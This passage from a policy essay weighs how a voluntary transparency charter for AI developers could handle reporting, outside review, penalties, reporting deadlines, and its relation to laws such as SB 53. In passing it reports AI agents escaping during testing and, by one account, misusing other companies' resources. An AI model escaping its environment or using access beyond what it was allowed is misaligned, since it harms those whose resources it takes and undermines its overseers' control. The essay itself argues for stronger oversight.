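The first item would need the most careful drafting. Companies that monitor their agents closely will find more escapes, so a ranking by raw numbers would make them look worse. Reports should also give the amount of testing and describe how the company detects an escape. In an invented example, one developer reports 80 escapes in 100,000 test runs (0.08%) and another reports five in 1,000 (0.5%). The second has fewer escapes but a higher rate, and even the rates would mislead if the second company had better monitoring.

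Items that repeat legal duties should deter few developers from joining. New York accepts a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information, and a charter could do the same. This would avoid the duplicate reporting that annoyed staff at NGOs. Requiring a count of escapes would probably drive away some members, especially after the Californian lawsuit. The count is worth more than a larger membership that reports only what the law already makes public, but perhaps not if every leading developer refused.

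### Who checks the reports

Adding outside review to a charter is easier than making it useful. The Charter's panel praised Oxfam for years after Haiti, and audits of chemical companies' management systems made no measurable difference. Reviewers who read only an AI developer's policies would probably do no better. If Bonta is right, OpenAI's statements about secure testing would have looked reassuring in the weeks when its agents were already misusing other companies' resources.

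Reviewers would need to choose which incidents to examine, read the company's logs and question staff without a manager present. They would also need to say publicly what the company had refused to show them, because secrecy laws can hide the most important facts even from reviewers with good access, as in Yahoo's case.

Qualified reviewers are expensive and scarce. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise that governments are struggling to pay for. Many people with that expertise work for the developers or hope to. A charter could pay reviewers from a fund that members pay into several years in advance and, unlike the NGOs' Charter, let people from outside the industry appoint them.

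Requiring outside inspection could deter many developers from signing, because few companies will open their logs to outsiders while competitors keep theirs closed. But OpenAI published independent reports on the Hugging Face incident, so at least one developer will accept outside scrutiny under enough pressure. A charter might start by requiring an outside review after any serious incident, and add routine inspections later.

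### What happens when a member fails

Expulsion is a poor main penalty for a charter with few members. The threat is hard to believe, and a company that leaves stops reporting. The UN Global Compact has removed many members, and this does not seem to have improved its members' conduct.

Small automatic penalties would be more credible. A charter's website could mark an item as missing the day after the deadline, without a vote and regardless of the member's size. The Global Compact's "non-communicating" label works similarly.

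A charter would need a separate rule for changes to promises. Under SB 53, a company can change its framework first and publish the new version up to 30 days later. A charter could instead require, say, 90 days' notice before a weaker promise takes effect, along with the company's reasons and an outside reviewer's opinion. This would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, but critics could have responded while the old promise still applied.

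The strongest penalties would come from outside the charter. If members stated in their public reports that they comply with it, a false statement would expose them to consumer-protection and unfair-competition claims. Their lawyers would then insist on narrower promises, and the text might fill up with phrases like the 2005 Charter's "aim to" and "seek to". A few narrow promises backed by penalties would still be more useful than many broad ones without them.

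### How often members report

A single yearly report suits governance and finances, which change slowly, but it is too slow for models and incidents. SB 53 already uses several timetables, and a charter could follow the same pattern:

| Event | Possible deadline for a public report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident | First notice within 15 days, fuller account within 90 |
| New major model, or large change to an existing one | Same day |
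| Risks from models in internal use | Every three months |
| Record of promises kept, changed and broken | Every year |

The dates are only suggestions, but the second row would rule out late model cards like Gemini's. It would also cover large changes made after training, which may not trigger a legal duty. The charter would have to define a large change by what the system can do that it couldn't do before, because a definition based on the amount of training would miss added tools or longer working time.

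More frequent reports would normally burden members, and the Charter loosened its reporting requirement partly because members found yearly reports too much work. The burden should be lighter for AI developers, which are far richer than most NGOs and must prepare much of this information for regulators anyway. Early incident notices would worry developers more, because a company may not yet know what happened and any errors could be used against it in a lawsuit. The notice could therefore be short and open to correction, with a later report explaining any changes.

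### Who could require membership

Judging by donor-backed codes for NGOs, uptake would increase most if someone with money or power required developers to take part. Governments are the obvious candidates because they buy AI services and license or supervise many of the businesses that use them. Bogen and colleagues suggest that public buyers consider developers' reports, but a buyer could go further and refuse to renew a contract while a required item was missing.

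A donor unhappy with Oxfam could fund many other charities, but a ministry that wants one of the best AI models has only a few sellers to choose from. If all of them refused to join the charter, the ministry might have to buy from one anyway. Several governments or large companies acting together would have a better chance of getting developers to join.

Insurers would have their own reason to want accurate reports, since they pay when things go wrong. They could offer lower premiums to members that let reviewers see their logs. But they have few past losses on which to base premiums, and they might refuse to cover the worst accidents. There is not yet good evidence that insurers would encourage accurate reporting by frontier developers.

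Compulsion also changes what membership means. A company that joins to keep a contract does not show that it is more careful than its rivals, and it has a reason to lobby for an easier list. Losing that signal is acceptable for a charter meant to produce comparable facts, because readers need the report whatever the company's reason for writing it.

### Does voluntary reporting lead to law or delay it?

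Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that it teaches governments what to require. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues for a similar approach within law, starting with structured transparency and gathering evidence for later rules. The history of safety frameworks supports their argument. Anthropic published the first in 2023, companies promised at Seoul to write more, and California then made frameworks compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. New York also adopted a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which California had dropped after an earlier bill failed.

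That earlier bill, SB 1047, is also the sceptics' best example. It would have required extensive testing and a way to shut models down, and it would have made developers strictly liable for some harms. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 replaced most of these requirements with disclosure. Legislators who can point to published frameworks may be less likely to ask whether the frameworks are any good. Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar danger in Europe. They think the discretion that codes give providers, and industry's role in setting standards, could weaken the rules for AI agents. The companies that signed the White House commitments expected regulation to replace them, but more than three years later the United States still has no comparable federal law.

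Neither history shows what would have happened without voluntary promises. Fisher Phillips attributes the veto of SB 1047 to fears about California's competitiveness, so voluntary reporting probably did not stop the bill. In the chemical industry, government rules came to cover most of what Responsible Care required, which suggests that a code need not prevent regulation. Voluntary reporting is most likely to affect the content of the law. Legislators find it easier to require what companies already do, so voluntary reporting probably hastens laws about reporting more than laws about conduct.

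Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for laws governing developers' conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

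David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term refers to companies shaping regulation to serve themselves, for example by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. Safety advocates had the opposite worry about a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn, which they thought was weaker than the main bill already there, The Next Web reported in October. Anthropic's bill would have overridden some state laws, though the company promised to rewrite that wording, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk.

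Sacks's charge has some merit, because a company that helps write the rules can favour tests it already passes. But the proposed delay and the power to block training would burden the companies with the strongest models most, including Anthropic. Rules that apply only above a high revenue threshold, as in California and New York, would also exempt most newcomers. The advocates' criticism is stronger, because a weak federal law that replaced stronger state laws would leave the public with less than it has now.

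A charter could test how serious companies are about such proposals. Risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs need no legislation, so Amodei and any rival who agrees with him could promise them now. Giving government the power to block training does require a law, and a company that waited 60 to 90 days might fall behind if its rivals did not. If developers ask for all five measures but adopt none of the first three, one could reasonably suspect that they prefer a law that may never pass.

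Two clauses could also make the charter harder to use as an excuse for inaction. One would end each promise once an equally strict law covered it. The other would commit members not to cite their membership as a reason to oppose legislation, which would put off companies that wanted a charter mainly to avoid regulation.
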